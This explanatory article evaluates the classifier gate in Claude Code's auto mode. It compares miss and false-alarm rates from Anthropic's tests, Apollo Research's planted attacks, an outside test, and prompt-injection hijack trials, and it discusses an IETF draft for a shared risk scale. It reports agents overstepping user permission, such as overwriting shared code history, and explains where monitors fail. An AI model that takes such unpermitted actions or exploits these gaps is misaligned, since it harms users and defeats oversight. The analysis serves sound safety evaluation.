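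The 17% may also be too low. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out violations that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast filter.

Most of the other evidence is synthetic. In its study with paid testers, Anthropic replaced one approval prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This is good evidence that auto mode's classifier is better than a tired human at spotting obvious danger, but the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted attacks into recorded coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

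An outside test gave much worse results. According to besthub.dev's summary, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers wrote 128 requests of varying specificity and risk for tasks such as cleaning up branches or restarting services. Claude Code took 253 actions in response, and auto mode missed 81% of those that overstepped. A language model labeled the actions, with some human checking.

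| Origin of the actions | Actions | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real: employees' tool calls | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
| Real: overstepping that someone noticed | 52 | 17% | – |
| Synthetic: attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Synthetic: commands planted in the testers' study | 1,053 | 11% | – |
| Synthetic: Apollo's attacks, after improvements | – | 7% | – |
| Agent's response to requests written for the outside test | 253 | 81% | 19.8% |

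Auto mode lets some actions, such as edits inside the project folder, go ahead without consulting the classifier, which helps explain the 81%. In the outside test, only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier, and its miss rate on those was 70%. This implies that the classifier never scored about 51 of the 115 missed actions, so no threshold could have caught them.

Even among the actions it did score, the classifier missed far more than in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic found that in most of its own misses, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite shared code history. Deliberately ambiguous requests are likely to cause this mistake often, so the 81% shows the risk of vague instructions but isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

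Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions for milder reasons, a smaller share of those sessions would contain serious harm even with a gate no better than manual approval.

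In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without the gate, so it had almost nothing to stop. The effect of a gate was clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the automatic review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI has since released a new version of that review.

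### What is harder than with memory

The coffee shop can lose a few parcels to learn how good its score is, but it is too dangerous to release a random 5% of blocked commands that would delete a production database. The cost formula also gives a threshold that is hard to test. If a block costs €5 and the deletion €5 million, the threshold is one in a million, and it would take about three million actions without a deletion to show that the risk is below it. Even Anthropic had too few real examples of overstepping to establish a 5% bound on the miss rate.

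Labelling can be easier because graders can label blocked actions as well as allowed ones, since whether an action exceeds the user's permission doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. Caldwell and colleagues' graders worked this way. But the correct labels are harder to determine. The shop can phone a customer to ask where she lives, while even experts may disagree about what a vague request permits, and the user may not have thought about it.

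Error rates per session are more informative than error rates per call, because an agent makes many calls in a session and its steps depend on one another. The runs in *ScopeJudge* averaged 49 calls. At a false-alarm rate of 7.2% per call, the judge would interrupt a harmless run of that length about 3.5 times. At 0.4%, it would interrupt roughly one such run in six if the errors were independent. Checking every step of a harmful plan may also add little protection, because a classifier that has mistaken a remark for consent may repeat the mistake each time. A gate that missed each step of a three-step plan 17% of the time would miss all three in only 0.5% of cases if its errors were independent, but the chance could be close to 17% if it repeated the same mistake.

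Attackers make past error rates even less useful because they can keep looking for new attacks. Apollo tested the improved classifier on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. It caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This is encouraging evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to known attacks.

Anthropic has added "hard denies" for the most serious actions, which the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. For these actions, it does not have to judge whether the user consented, which is where most of the examined misses arose. But a hard deny works only if the classifier identifies the action as forbidden, whereas a missing permission blocks the action however it is classified.

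Model updates can shift the scores, as happened with guarded language models in earlier tests, and can also change what the agent attempts. A company that replaces its agent but keeps its judge therefore still needs new labelled actions. *ScopeJudge* includes runs from five agent models, but with 13 to 27 runs for each, it can show only roughly whether a judge works equally well with all of them.

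### What a shared risk scale would need

If every maker defines its scores differently, a company that uses several agents can't apply one policy to all of them. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes a common interface. It is one person's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and it has no formal standing there.

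Before an action, the system derives a requirement from a risk signal. For an agent's task, the requirement can range from letting the agent act alone to waiting for a person's authorisation. The action proceeds only once the system has met the requirement. The audit record contains the risk value, the method that produced it, the requirement, and whether the system met it before the action.

The draft leaves open how to calculate the risk and how to turn it into a level. Two systems are compatible if they use the same action types, ordered levels, requirements for satisfying each level, and record format. The same risk score can still measure different things in each system. One maker's 0.2 might be the chance that an address is false, and another's the chance that a parcel is lost. The company would then have no basis for a common threshold, even though the records are compatible.

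A shared scale would also need a definition of failure, a unit such as one action or one session, and a period in which the failure has to appear. Makers would have to state the population they calibrated the score on, its base rate of failure, and the number of real failures in it. Severity needs a separate field because the blocking threshold depends on it.

The audit record could help collect this evidence, but it has no field for what happened after the action. Its "outcome" field records only whether the system met the requirement. To test calibration, a company would have to link each record to a later result. It would also have to store the scorer's version and, for any blocked action released at random, the probability of release.

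Zagarella also describes an optional rule that raises the level of oversight immediately after one failed check and lowers it after a sustained run of good results. The caution is sensible, but the draft doesn't specify how long that run must be. If a company chose 50 checks, an agent that fails 2% of its checks would have a 36% chance of passing them all.
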